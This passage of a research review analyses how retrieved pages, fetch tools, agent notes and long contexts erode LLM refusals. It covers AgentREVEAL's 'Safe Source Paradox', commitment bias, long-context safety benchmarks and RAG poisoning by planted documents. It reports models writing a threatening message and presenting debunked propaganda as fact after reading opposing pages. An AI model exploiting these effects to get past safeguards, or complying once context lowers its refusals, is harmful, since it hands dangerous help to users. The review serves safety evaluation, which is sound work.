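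GPT-4 was instructed to score stance by how completely a page provided what the request wanted, rather than by the opinion it expressed. A page that supplies the requested material in full scores 5, and one that only warns or argues against it scores 1. Enabling pages are therefore close to oracle documents, and opposing pages are close to on-topic documents. Pages with higher scores differ in how much usable information they contain as well as in tone. Pages that condemned an act while explaining it in detail would help to separate information from tone, but raters tended to disagree about these pages, and the researchers removed the clearly ambiguous ones.

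The opposing pages are also an unusual sample of safety advice, because they came from searches that were all for neutral or enabling pages. They are what a search engine returns to someone looking for help with the harmful act. That makes them suitable for studying malicious users but less informative about a company's collection of safety manuals.

Nawal and colleagues acknowledge that pages at different levels of stance may also differ in length, authority and wording. They compared pages for the same request and shortened long pages by a single rule, which removes some of these differences. The dataset lists the length of each page, so a researcher with access could check whether length explains part of the results.

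### Four ways to deliver a page

The main tests used eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). These are the mean scores in the four arms:

| Arm | What happens | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The model receives the request alone | 1.80 |
| Inline | The page's text is already in the prompt with the request | 2.47 |
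| Agent | The model receives the request with a web address, fetches the page with a tool, then answers | 2.66 |
| DEFER | The model fetches the page in a harmless first turn and receives the request in the next turn | 2.44 |

The difference between Inline and Control measures the effect of giving the model the page. It is 0.67 points, more than three quarters of the 0.86-point rise from Control to Agent, so most of the added harm does not require a tool.

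Agent scored 0.19 points higher than Inline on average across eight models, though it scored lower for three of them. This difference is meant to measure the effect of the tool call. The researchers also ran a version of Inline with tags around the page that made it look like a tool's output. Agent still scored higher for eight of nine models, by 0.17 points on average over all nine, so the look of the text does not explain the gap.

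The fetch tool itself might affect refusals. The system prompt for Agent describes the tool and tells the model to use it, while the prompt for Inline does not. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found that making tools available can reduce refusals even when the prompt tells the model to answer in prose. When they gave no instruction to call a tool, refusals fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points, with the largest drop in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 55%. However, their tools could carry out the harmful request, whereas a fetch tool only opens a page, so the effect in AgentREVEAL may be much smaller. They also measured refusals differently once tools were available, checking for harmful tool calls instead of having a judge read the answer.

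Another problem with Llama's results in AgentREVEAL is that GPT-4o scored bare tool calls as if they were answers. After fetching the page, Llama produced such a call instead of an answer in 699 of 1,479 cases, or 47%. In 575 of these cases it tried to fetch a page again, and in the other 124 it called a tool that did not exist. The total is larger than 1,405 probably because the researchers later removed 74 mislabelled pages.

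Nawal and colleagues argue that this does not lower Llama's harm score, because calls to invented tools with harmful contents score high. That argument covers the 124 calls to invented tools but not the 575 repeated fetches. If every repeated fetch scored 1, the remaining outputs would need a mean of about 2.7 to produce Llama's published Agent score of 2.05. Llama's small rise over its baseline of 1.76 may therefore reflect its handling of tools more than its safeguards.

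### Fetching the page before the request

The comparison between Agent and DEFER is cleaner because both give the model the same tool and the same page. The main difference is whether the model receives the harmful request before it fetches the page. Agent scored higher in seven of the eight models, by 0.22 points on average. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to what they call commitment bias, in which a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse afterwards.

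DEFER also adds a turn to the conversation, which might give the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers ran six models on enabling pages and put a harmless exchange before the ordinary Agent prompt. Harm fell by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for DEFER, so the extra turn could account for about a third of DEFER's effect in this test. Adding more harmless turns between the fetch and the request lowered harm by another 0.11 points at first, then had almost no further effect.

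Models seem to understand a page better with DEFER, where they fetch it first, than with Agent. On 94 harmless questions about Wikipedia pages, seven models averaged 85.0% accuracy with DEFER and 68.5% with Agent. Poor understanding made Gemma-7B look safer in the study by An and colleagues, but it probably doesn't explain why models complied less often with harmful requests under DEFER. This makes commitment bias a more plausible explanation, although the experiment shows only that the order matters, and a model may behave differently after a fetch for other reasons.

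The gap also varies by model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it shrank from 0.41 points at 3 billion parameters to 0.21 at 32 billion.

### Opposing, enabling and irrelevant pages

To study the content of the pages, Nawal and colleagues kept the Agent arm and changed the page. The last column in this table comes from pages with a relevance of 1:

| Model | No page | Opposing | Enabling | Irrelevant |
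|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.64 | 3.62 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.65 | 3.27 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.10 | 2.93 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.81 | 1.36 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.32 | 3.03 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.25 | 2.91 | 1.72 |

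Opposing pages raised the mean in seven of the eight models. The researchers call this the Safe Source Paradox and report an average rise of 25%. Percentages mean little here because the scale starts at 1, and the same change is a 56% rise when measured from 1.

The four Qwen models account for most of the effect. Their scores rose by an average of 0.70 points with opposing pages, compared with 0.20 for the other four models. This fits the Wikipedia results of Indira Saravanan and Fraser better than the headline result suggests, since a Qwen model stood out there too.

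The published confidence intervals suggest that the true effect may be smaller. For all four Qwen models, the rise in the table lies above its 95% interval. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rise is 0.97 and the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.87. The intervals for the overall difference between Agent and Control show the same mismatch, but those for Agent and DEFER do not, so the researchers may have calculated the mismatched intervals from a different set of baseline scores. The midpoints of the eight intervals average 0.26 points instead of 0.45. Five of the intervals still exclude zero.

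The mean can also rise without harmful answers, because the scoring rules give a plain refusal 1 and a response with a warning or some general information 2. A model that reads a page of warnings and passes them on could therefore score higher than one that simply refuses. If 45% of the responses moved from 1 to 2, the mean would rise by 0.45. This is not what happened in the two Qwen models examined closely. On 26 of 100 sampled requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with the opposing page than without it, and its answers to those 26 averaged 4.15. For the other models, the share of harmful answers with opposing pages would be more informative than the mean.

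Average harm barely changed across the middle levels of the stance scale. It was 2.73 at level 2 and 2.71 at levels 3 and 4, even though a level 2 page only discusses the subject and a level 4 page provides most of what the request asks for. In the Wikipedia tests, by contrast, the presence of the answer made a very large difference. This may be because Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts and checked them against a reference, while some HarmBench requests ask for a piece of writing, such as a threat or a false news item, which a model can produce without any facts from the page.

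### What an irrelevant page changes

With irrelevant pages, the average fell to 1.72, slightly below the baseline of 1.80. In a second run, it matched the baseline. Fetching a page is therefore not enough to raise harm on average, which is further evidence against Yu and colleagues' claim that the mere presence of retrieved text does so.

Unlike the random documents discussed so far, some of the irrelevant pages were harmful. They covered attacks on cash machines, an illegal drug and a software vulnerability, and some gave detailed instructions. The researchers paired them with requests on other subjects. Even a very harmful page can therefore have little effect if it is unrelated to the request. However, there were only 15 such pages, five for each subject, and the researchers reused them for almost every request.

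As in the Wikipedia tests, the wording of the prompt complicates the comparison. In the Agent arm, the user asks the model to open the page and fulfil the request "based on the content", so the model may refuse simply because an irrelevant page lacks the information it needs. Gemma's fall from 2.02 to 1.36 looks like an example, since a page about cash machines should not make a model more likely to refuse on safety grounds than it was without a page.

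One of the follow-up tests nearly removes this problem. Six models fetched an encyclopedia article about bicycles in the first turn, then received a harmful request that did not mention the page in the second. They were free to answer from memory, and their mean was 1.74, against 1.80 for the same models in the Control arm. An irrelevant page and a tool call did not make them noticeably less safe on average, even without an instruction that encouraged them to decline.

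Nawal and colleagues compared the bicycle article with ordinary DEFER and found a difference of 0.92 points, but they did not test a relevant page followed by the same plain request. The DEFER prompt told the model to work from the page it had fetched, so the instruction changed along with the relevance. Some of the difference may come from asking the model to treat the request as a reading task.

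### Adding up relevance, commitment and stance

A simple formula combines the three influences:

harm = baseline + R + C + S

R is the effect of a relevant page, C is the effect of fetching it after seeing the harmful request, and S is the further effect of a page that does more than oppose the request. The published averages give a value for each term:

- The baseline is the Control score, 1.80.
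- C is the difference between Agent and DEFER, 0.22.
- S is the Agent score at a given level of stance minus the score with opposing pages. It is 0 for opposing pages, 0.66 for enabling ones and 0.41 on average.
- R is whatever remains of the rise with opposing pages: 2.25 − 1.80 − 0.22 = 0.23.

For an enabling page, the formula gives 1.80 + 0.23 + 0.22 + 0.66 = 2.91, which matches the observed score. This match does not test the formula, because its terms were estimated from the same scores. R is the least certain term. It is a remainder, so it includes any errors in the other terms, as well as the effects of the tool and the changed instruction.

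The formula assumes that the terms do not affect one another, so when a page is irrelevant, R should drop to zero while C and S keep their values. The predicted harm for irrelevant pages of mixed stance is therefore 1.80 + 0.22 + 0.41 = 2.43. The observed score was 1.72, or 1.80 in the second run.

The assumption therefore fails badly. With relevant pages, harm averaged over all levels of stance was 0.41 points higher than with opposing pages alone. With irrelevant pages, that difference was only 0.02 points. The gap between Agent and DEFER also shrank, from 0.22 to 0.12. Relevance works more like a switch:

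harm = baseline + relevance × (R + C + S)

Here relevance is 1 for a relevant page and 0 for an irrelevant one. This version is still too simple, because 0.12 points of the commitment effect remain when it should be zero. Commitment and stance may also affect each other. In the six models tested separately with enabling pages, the gap between Agent and DEFER was 0.29 points, compared with an average of 0.22 for the same models across all levels of stance.

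The additive version could mislead an operator because it implies that moving the fetch to an earlier turn has a benefit of about 0.22 points whatever the collection contains. The results suggest that the benefit would be smaller in a system that often retrieves irrelevant pages and perhaps larger in one that retrieves detailed instructions.

### Where the harmful details come from

Opposing pages should contain little that helps with a harmful request, so Nawal and colleagues suspect that the details in the answers come from the model. In this process, which they call topical activation, even a disapproving page about a dangerous subject leads the model to recall related knowledge from training and use it in its answer. An and colleagues proposed the same kind of recall to explain their Wikipedia results.

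In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a threatening message when it had no web page. After fetching a guide for emergency wardens, it wrote the message and added that such threats are illegal. In another case, Llama-3.1-8B read an article that debunked a piece of war propaganda and then wrote an encyclopedia passage presenting the propaganda as fact, with citations that were not in the article.

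The researchers tested for this pattern more systematically in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on 100 sampled requests each. In the cases where an opposing page raised harm, GPT-4o gave the pages mean scores of 2.35 (7B) and 1.93 (14B), and the models' answers 4.15 and 4.29. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear in the page. This rules out simple copying but not paraphrasing, which would also produce mostly new sequences. Some of the pages also contained useful material, since a score near 2 allows for some general information and a safety filter flagged about a fifth of the opposing pages as unsafe.

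To sample what each model already knew, they also removed its tendency to refuse and made the same request without a page. When the model was given an opposing page, its answer shared more words with this "unlocked" answer than with the page in 79% of cases for the smaller model and 91% for the larger one. These percentages come from only 14 and 11 cases, respectively.

The similarity measure also favors the unlocked answer. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both texts combined, so a long page scores low even if it supplied every word of the answer. If an answer uses 200 distinct words, all found on a page with 2,000, their similarity is 200/2,000, or 0.10. If the unlocked answer also has 200 distinct words but shares only 80 with the first answer, the similarity is 80/320, or 0.25. The first answer would seem to come from memory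 although every word in it was on the page. Two answers to the same request by the same model are also likely to resemble each other in format and phrasing.

A better test is whether the effect depends on what the model knows. With opposing pages, both models gave more harmful answers to requests that their unlocked versions could fulfil than to requests they could not. The mean scores were 3.73 and 2.40 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.15 and 2.25 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a model may be more willing to answer the requests it can fulfil, with or without a page. After the researchers adjusted for each request's Control score, a clear relationship between the unlocked model's ability and harmfulness remained only in the larger model.

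One result for Qwen2.5-7B counts against this account. An opposing page raised harm for 15.6% of the requests that the unlocked model could fulfil and 34.5% of those it could not. About 19 of the 26 increases were for requests on which the model had shown no sign of harmful knowledge to activate. Nawal and colleagues reply that the requests it could fulfil already had high scores without a page, so they had less room to rise. That may be right, but it doesn't explain where the content came from in the 19 cases. The unlocking may have failed, or the model may have repurposed facts from the page.

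### Removing the dangerous words

The masking experiment asks which part of the page matters. GPT-4o rewrote each opposing page, replacing terms from the harmful subject with neutral ones while keeping the warnings and the sentence structure. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately":

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
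|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Opposing page with the subject masked | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

Most of the tendency to refuse returned when the subject was masked, so the disapproving tone probably did not cause the harm. The unrelated page had the same length and reached the model through the same tool call, so those factors are also unlikely explanations.

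The results are weaker evidence about memory. A masked page no longer covers the subject of the request, so a model asked to work from it may begin with "Unfortunately" because the information is missing. The measure uses only the first word, so it would count this as a refusal. It also cannot show that a relevant page helps the model recall knowledge. The page may instead make the request look like an ordinary reading task, so that the model is more likely to use knowledge it could already recall.

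Selection probably exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers tested only requests for which the opposing page had made the model more harmful. Some of those requests must have been borderline, so almost any change to the page could have made the model refuse again. Rewriting the pages without removing the dangerous terms would have shown how much of the recovery came from rewriting alone.

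The sample sizes also need an explanation. Nawal and colleagues report 50 such requests for each model, drawn from the same 100, but their source-tracing results list only 26 and 28.

There is good evidence that relevance is the trigger, at least for the Qwen models. The evidence that the harmful details come from the models' memory is weaker, because it covers only two models from one family and most of it would look similar if the models had become more willing to answer. Scoring whether the page states, implies or omits each harmful detail would test the memory explanation more directly than counting shared words.

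### Summaries and selected passages

Many RAG systems shorten a page before passing it to the generator. Nawal and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with six of the models. In one, GPT-4o reduced each page to a 400-word summary of its subject, claims and stance. In the other, the software split the page into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens, and BM25 selected the five that best matched the harmful request. These are the shares of responses that scored 3 or higher:

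| Model | No page | Full page | Summary | Selected pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4% | 62.9% | 60.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 67.5% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.6% | 58.3% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4% | 39.0% | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 41.7% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.9% | 12.0% | 13.4% | 19.9% |
| Average | 22.2% | 46.9% | 38.9% | 45.4% |

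Summarizing the pages removed about a third of the added harm on average, and all of it for Llama. A summary is shorter than the full page and loses its layout and much of its detail, so at least one of these differences probably contributes to the full page's effect. They can't account for all of it, because most of the added harm remained in four of the six models.

Selecting pieces made little difference on average, but it produced a fall of 12 points for Qwen2.5-14B and rises of about 8 points for Granite and Phi. BM25 chose the pieces using the harmful request as its query, so it kept the passages closest to what the user wanted. In that respect, the selected pieces resemble the context an ordinary RAG system would supply.

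### Smaller effects in closed models

Nawal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with six closed models, all of them now old. The table shows the change in mean harm from Control to Agent with an opposing page, and the gap between Agent and DEFER with the same kind of page:

| Model | Effect of an opposing page | Agent minus DEFER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
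| Claude Sonnet | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

(The Claude row combines two versions, 3.5 for the opposing pages and 3.7 for the comparison with DEFER.)

The first three models refused nearly everything when given no web page, and Claude's baseline was exactly 1.00. A rise of 0.07 points would result if fewer than 2% of requests went from full refusal to full compliance. For Claude, almost all of the rise came from cybercrime. The results for these three models are consistent with the Safe Source Paradox, but they are weak evidence for it because so few answers were involved.

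DeepSeek-V3 reverses the commitment effect. It gave responses scoring 3 or higher to 23.1% of requests in the Agent arm and 32.7% in the DEFER arm, so adopting DEFER as a safety measure would have made this model less safe.

The table's figures for the effect of opposing pages also exclude copyright requests, on which the closed models behaved very differently. On these requests, opposing pages lowered the scores of Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and both Gemini models by between 1.75 and 3.38 points. If copyright requests were weighted by their number, the overall effect would be negative for at least three of the six models.

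Nawal and colleagues excluded them because an opposing page about copyright usually discusses enforcement instead of the work the user asked for. That reasoning is reasonable, but it applies to other subjects too. For example, a guide to handling threats still counted as relevant even though it is not a threat. The fall may be another case of missing information, in which a model that would have recited a text from memory declines because the page does not contain it.

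All of these figures come from tests in which the user supplied a web address and told the model to read the page. The researchers also gave some of the models the fetch tool and an instruction to consult the web, but no address. In that setup, Qwen2.5-3B tried to fetch something for 85.1% of the harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. In a live system, a model that seldom retrieves for harmful requests will seldom receive a relevant page, however strongly one would affect its response.

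## Separating what documents say from how long they are

Most of the tests described so far changed the length of the prompt along with its content. An and colleagues lengthened the prompt by adding documents, and the four-condition benchmark mostly compared one oracle document with three on-topic ones. Length could therefore explain part of any difference these tests found.

Length could weaken a model's safeguards in several ways. Developers often put safety rules in a system instruction at the start of the prompt, and documents placed after it push the user's question further from those rules. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues, without measuring the effect, that the system instruction also gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. A 300-token instruction makes up 60% of a 500-token prompt but only 3% of a 10,000-token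 one, though a model need not spread its attention evenly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that a long context may also weaken safeguards because most safety training used short prompts.

### An agent that reads its own notes

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested length and content separately in agents that learn from experience. After each task, the agent writes short notes on what it learned. For each new task, the software retrieves the most relevant notes, three by default, and adds them to the prompt. The model does not change, so this is a kind of RAG in which the agent writes its own documents.

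The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks and then received harmful ones. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for web browsers, and SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous tasks in a simulated home. On a third test, GPT-4o carried out more harmful tasks as the number of retrieved notes increased. In the simulated home, Qwen3-14B did worse with seven or nine notes than with one or three. But more notes also make the prompt longer, so these results do not show whether the content of the notes or the length of the prompt caused the changes.

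For the control, the researchers removed the notes and had GPT-4o pad the system instruction with extra description until it made up for the average length of the notes. These are the shares of harmful tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | BrowserART, no notes | With notes | With padding | SafeAgentBench, no notes | With notes | With padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
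| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

On BrowserART, the notes raised the rate by an average of 12.2 points and the padding by 1.4. On SafeAgentBench, the notes raised it by 6.5 points and the padding lowered it by 0.7. A simple ratio gives the share of the rise that length does not explain:

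content share = (rate with notes − rate with padding) / (rate with notes − rate with neither)

For GPT-4o on BrowserART, this ratio is (51 − 38) / (51 − 37), or 93%. The ratio is imprecise for a single model, since Claude's total rise on BrowserART, for example, is five tasks. But all five models did worse with notes than with padding on both sets, which is good evidence that the content of the notes matters.

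The control is much weaker evidence about long documents, because the notes are short. In the published household example, the three notes contain about 160 words and the padding about 170. The Wikipedia passages in the study by An and colleagues came to roughly 800 words or more. The experiment therefore suggests that a couple of hundred extra words do little harm, but thousands might do more.

The padding also became part of the system instruction, while the notes stood between that instruction and the task. Location can affect whether models follow an instruction. In an experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instruction 26% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated it. GPT-4o could also add clarifications and constraints as it wrote the padding, which may have made some agents more careful. That might explain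 why two models fell below their baselines on SafeAgentBench.

Removing the notes may also have removed an instruction. In other published examples, the notes begin with a request to discuss whether each one is useful "and then take action". A better control would keep that request and replace the notes with irrelevant ones of the same length.

Some of the rise in unsafe responses came from corrected formatting rather than a loss of safeguards. Annotators examined cases in which adding notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude on SafeAgentBench, they attributed 38.9% of these cases mainly to formatting. The notes had corrected the layout of the answer, so the agent could complete a task it had previously failed. Part of Claude's baseline safety score, like Gemma-7B's, therefore reflected an inability to complete tasks.

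Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output at each layer of Qwen3-32B. The notes' influence stayed strong through the deepest layers, while the padding's influence faded. This fits their explanation, but the padding mostly restated the existing instructions and so had little to add, and a strong influence on the output is not necessarily harmful.

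It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary documents. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the context made susceptible models misbehave on unrelated questions when the prompt presented them as behavior to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. An agent's notes on how to complete tasks resemble behavior to continue, while a retrieved article is usually evidence to consult.

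### Thousands of tokens of blank space

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested much longer fillers. They split each problem into two parts, the evidence needed to solve it and the question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them without changing either.

The first filler was a set of essays by Paul Graham, and the second was blank space. For the third, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, although the gap between them remained. In a further test, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stood right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost at about 30,000 tokens:

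| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blank space | Masked text | Blank space before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up variables | 96% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| School mathematics | 88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Writing code | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

(Accuracy without filler varied by up to 2 points between experiments.)

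The essays lowered scores more than blank space did on every task, so content matters here too. But blank space still reduced them by between 7 and 48 points. Distraction can't explain the losses with masked text, because the model could not read it. Moving the evidence next to the question cut the loss on the variables task from 48 points to 20 but made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions. The prompt's total length and the evidence's distance from the question both seem to matter, to a degree that depends on the task.

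In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, Llama's copying score on the multiple-choice questions was 97%, the same as without filler, although its accuracy had fallen by 24 points. So Llama was probably still finding the evidence. But Mistral-7B's retrieval did get worse, and its copying score on the same questions fell by 29 points.

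Larger models were much less sensitive to blank space. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and none on the variables task.

Du and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety, so their results cannot show whether a long prompt makes a model more willing to help with a harmful request. They do show why harm rates at different prompt lengths are hard to compare. If a longer prompt lowers a model's accuracy on harmless questions by 20 points, the model may also answer fewer harmful questions correctly, which could hide a loss of safeguards.

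### Harmful requests in long contexts

To measure safety directly, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, which averaged 5,424 words. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 74.2% of the instructions without the documents and 13.4% with them. (A separate 2024 work, also called *LongSafety*, uses multiple-choice questions.)

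The two figures are not directly comparable because the test with documents was stricter. With documents, the model answered twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after them, and both answers had to be safe. Without documents, it needed only one safe answer. If every instruction that failed the stricter test still got one safe answer, 56.7% of Llama's answers with documents were safe. Its safety did fall, but perhaps by only 17.5 points instead of 60.8. By the same reasoning, Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety may have fallen by as little as 1 point, although its score fell from 89.9% to 77.7%.

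To separate content from length, Lu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 400 of the instructions. They compared the original documents with random words and with documents about other kinds of harm, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original documents, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. Content made a clear difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but relatively little to the two Llama models. This suggests that much of the Llama models' loss of safety came from having a long context at all, though the stricter scoring may explain some of it.

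This seems to conflict with the low harm rates that Indira Saravanan and Fraser found with random documents, but their models' refusals over missing information may have hidden an effect of length. That is less likely in LongSafety, because many of its instructions ask for ideas or a piece of writing, which a model can produce whatever the documents contain.

Lu and colleagues also varied the length of the context for 200 instructions. They cut the documents into 100-word paragraphs, ranked them by relevance to the harmful subject, and kept the most relevant ones for the shorter versions. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. This again suggests that length matters more for Llama, but the longer versions also contained more material on the harmful subject, so the experiment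 does not isolate the effect of length.

Content and length are also hard to separate in conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. Earlier harmful requests and partial concessions also accumulated in the context, and the researchers do not treat the added context as the only cause of the decline.

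Unrelated text seems to reduce safety less when the harmful request is explicit. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed openly harmful requests in passages from unrelated books. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55% and accounts for more than half of the average drop. The judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request, so partial help did not count as unsafe.

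Longer contexts can raise or lower an agent's refusal rate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens to tasks from AgentHarm. According to the abstract, adding random tokens raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate from about 5% to 40% and lowered Grok 4 Fast's from about 80% to 10%, though the results section puts Grok's fall at only about half. Neither change reliably indicates better or worse safeguards. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its new refusals may have come from confusion. Grok's score fell to zero, so it could no longer do the work even though it refused less.

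The type and position of the text also mattered. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the filler was unrelated fiction, followed by Wikipedia text related to the task category, random tokens, and finally other tasks. Text placed before the task did less damage than text placed after it.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents stop following rules in long contexts. The agents read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. They then worked on a software fault while extra tool descriptions added about 10,000 tokens to the context. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number.

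To test the effect of length, Gamage replaced the descriptions of cloud tools with neutral ones about monitoring. In the two models tested this way, content accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect of the extra descriptions. The neutral descriptions were 29% longer on average, so if length does harm, the control probably overstates length's share of the effect. Mistral was not tested this way, and all the rules concerned formatting. Safety training reinforces refusals of harmful requests but not rules such as a ban on bullet points, so refusals may last longer.

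### Choosing a filler

No filler changes only the length of a prompt:

| Filler | What it keeps the same | What it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Blank space | Token count, with no new subject | An unusual prompt, in which the gap may look like the end of the documents |
| Repeated text | Token count and vocabulary | Extra emphasis on whatever the text contains, and a pattern that the model may continue |
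| Random articles | Token count, ordinary prose and document format | New subjects, and a reason to reply that information is missing |
| Shuffled on-topic text | Token count and the words of the harmful subject | Unreadable prose, or usable facts if whole sentences survive |

Random articles are the best general choice for testing RAG because they look like something a retriever might return. Their main drawback is that the model may refuse because information is missing, but this is less of a problem when the oracle document is also present. Blank space is a useful second check because it gives the model nothing to read. Repeated text is riskier because repeating a safety rule could make a model more cautious, and repeating a harmful passage could make it less cautious.

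Nawal and colleagues removed the dangerous words from a page and kept its structure. A different test could shuffle the words of on-topic text, which would keep the vocabulary but destroy the statements. If the harm rate stayed high, the subject alone would be a likely cause. The shuffling has to break up individual sentences, because instructions listed in the wrong order may still be useful.

A length-matched safety test needs equal token counts, equal numbers of documents and a fixed position for the document that contains the answer. For example, every context could hold three documents of 1,000 tokens each, with the same random articles first and third. The second document would be the oracle document in one condition, an on-topic document in another and a random article in a third. The system instruction and the question would stay in the same places in every condition.

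The filler should match the length of the documents for each question, not just on average as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. If one question has 500 tokens of documents and another has 5,000, giving both 2,750 tokens of filler matches the average but neither question. Tokens should also be counted separately for each model, because models divide text into tokens differently. If the experimenter shortens an oracle document to fit, someone has to check that it still contains the answer.

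The experimenter can measure the effect of length by lengthening only the random articles and rerunning the test, with harmless questions at both lengths. If harmful answers become more common while accuracy on the harmless questions stays the same or falls, weaker safeguards are a more likely explanation than better reading.

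## Planted harmful documents: retrieval, use and needless refusal

The documents in the tests described so far mostly came from Wikipedia or the open web. In others, researchers plant harmful documents in the collection or the context. Most of this work concerns poisoning, in which an attacker adds a text to the collection so that the system answers an ordinary question wrongly, repeats a hidden advertisement or refuses to answer. The users in these tests ask harmless questions, so "harm" usually means the wrong answer that the attacker chose.

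For a planted document to do harm, the retriever has to return it and the generator has to use it. Some bad answers also occur when the retriever misses the document:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(harm | not retrieved)

This is the mixture formula from the first section, with a planted document in place of the oracle document.

Suppose that System A's retriever returns the planted document for 80% of questions, and its generator uses the document 30% of the time when it is retrieved. For System B, the figures are 30% and 80%. If neither system gives bad answers otherwise, both have a harm rate of 24%. Giving System A the retriever from System B would lower its harm rate to 9%, but giving it System B's generator would raise the rate to 64%. For System B, switching to System A's generator would lower the rate to 9%, and switching to System A's retriever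 would raise it to 64%. An operator who knew only the overall harm rate could easily replace the wrong part.

### Bad answers that the document did not cause

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how often the attacker's answer appears for reasons other than the planted passage. They planted one passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Llama-3-8B's output contained the attacker's answer for 60 questions when the collection included the planted passages and for 17 without them.

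For 46 questions, the attacker's answer appeared only with the poisoned collection. In 45 of these, it disappeared when the researchers removed the planted passages from the context and reran the model. The planted passages therefore account for about 45 of the 60 cases, so the raw count overstates their effect by a third. The overstatement was much smaller on Natural Questions, where 60 of 64 cases passed both checks.

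Even 45 is probably too high, because a program counted every output that contained the attacker's answer, including those that mentioned it only to reject it. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model endorsed that answer, the count fell from 60 to 35, with 9 more uncertain. In a check by human annotators, GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 64 of the 69 outputs where it gave a definite label, but it was uncertain about another 26.

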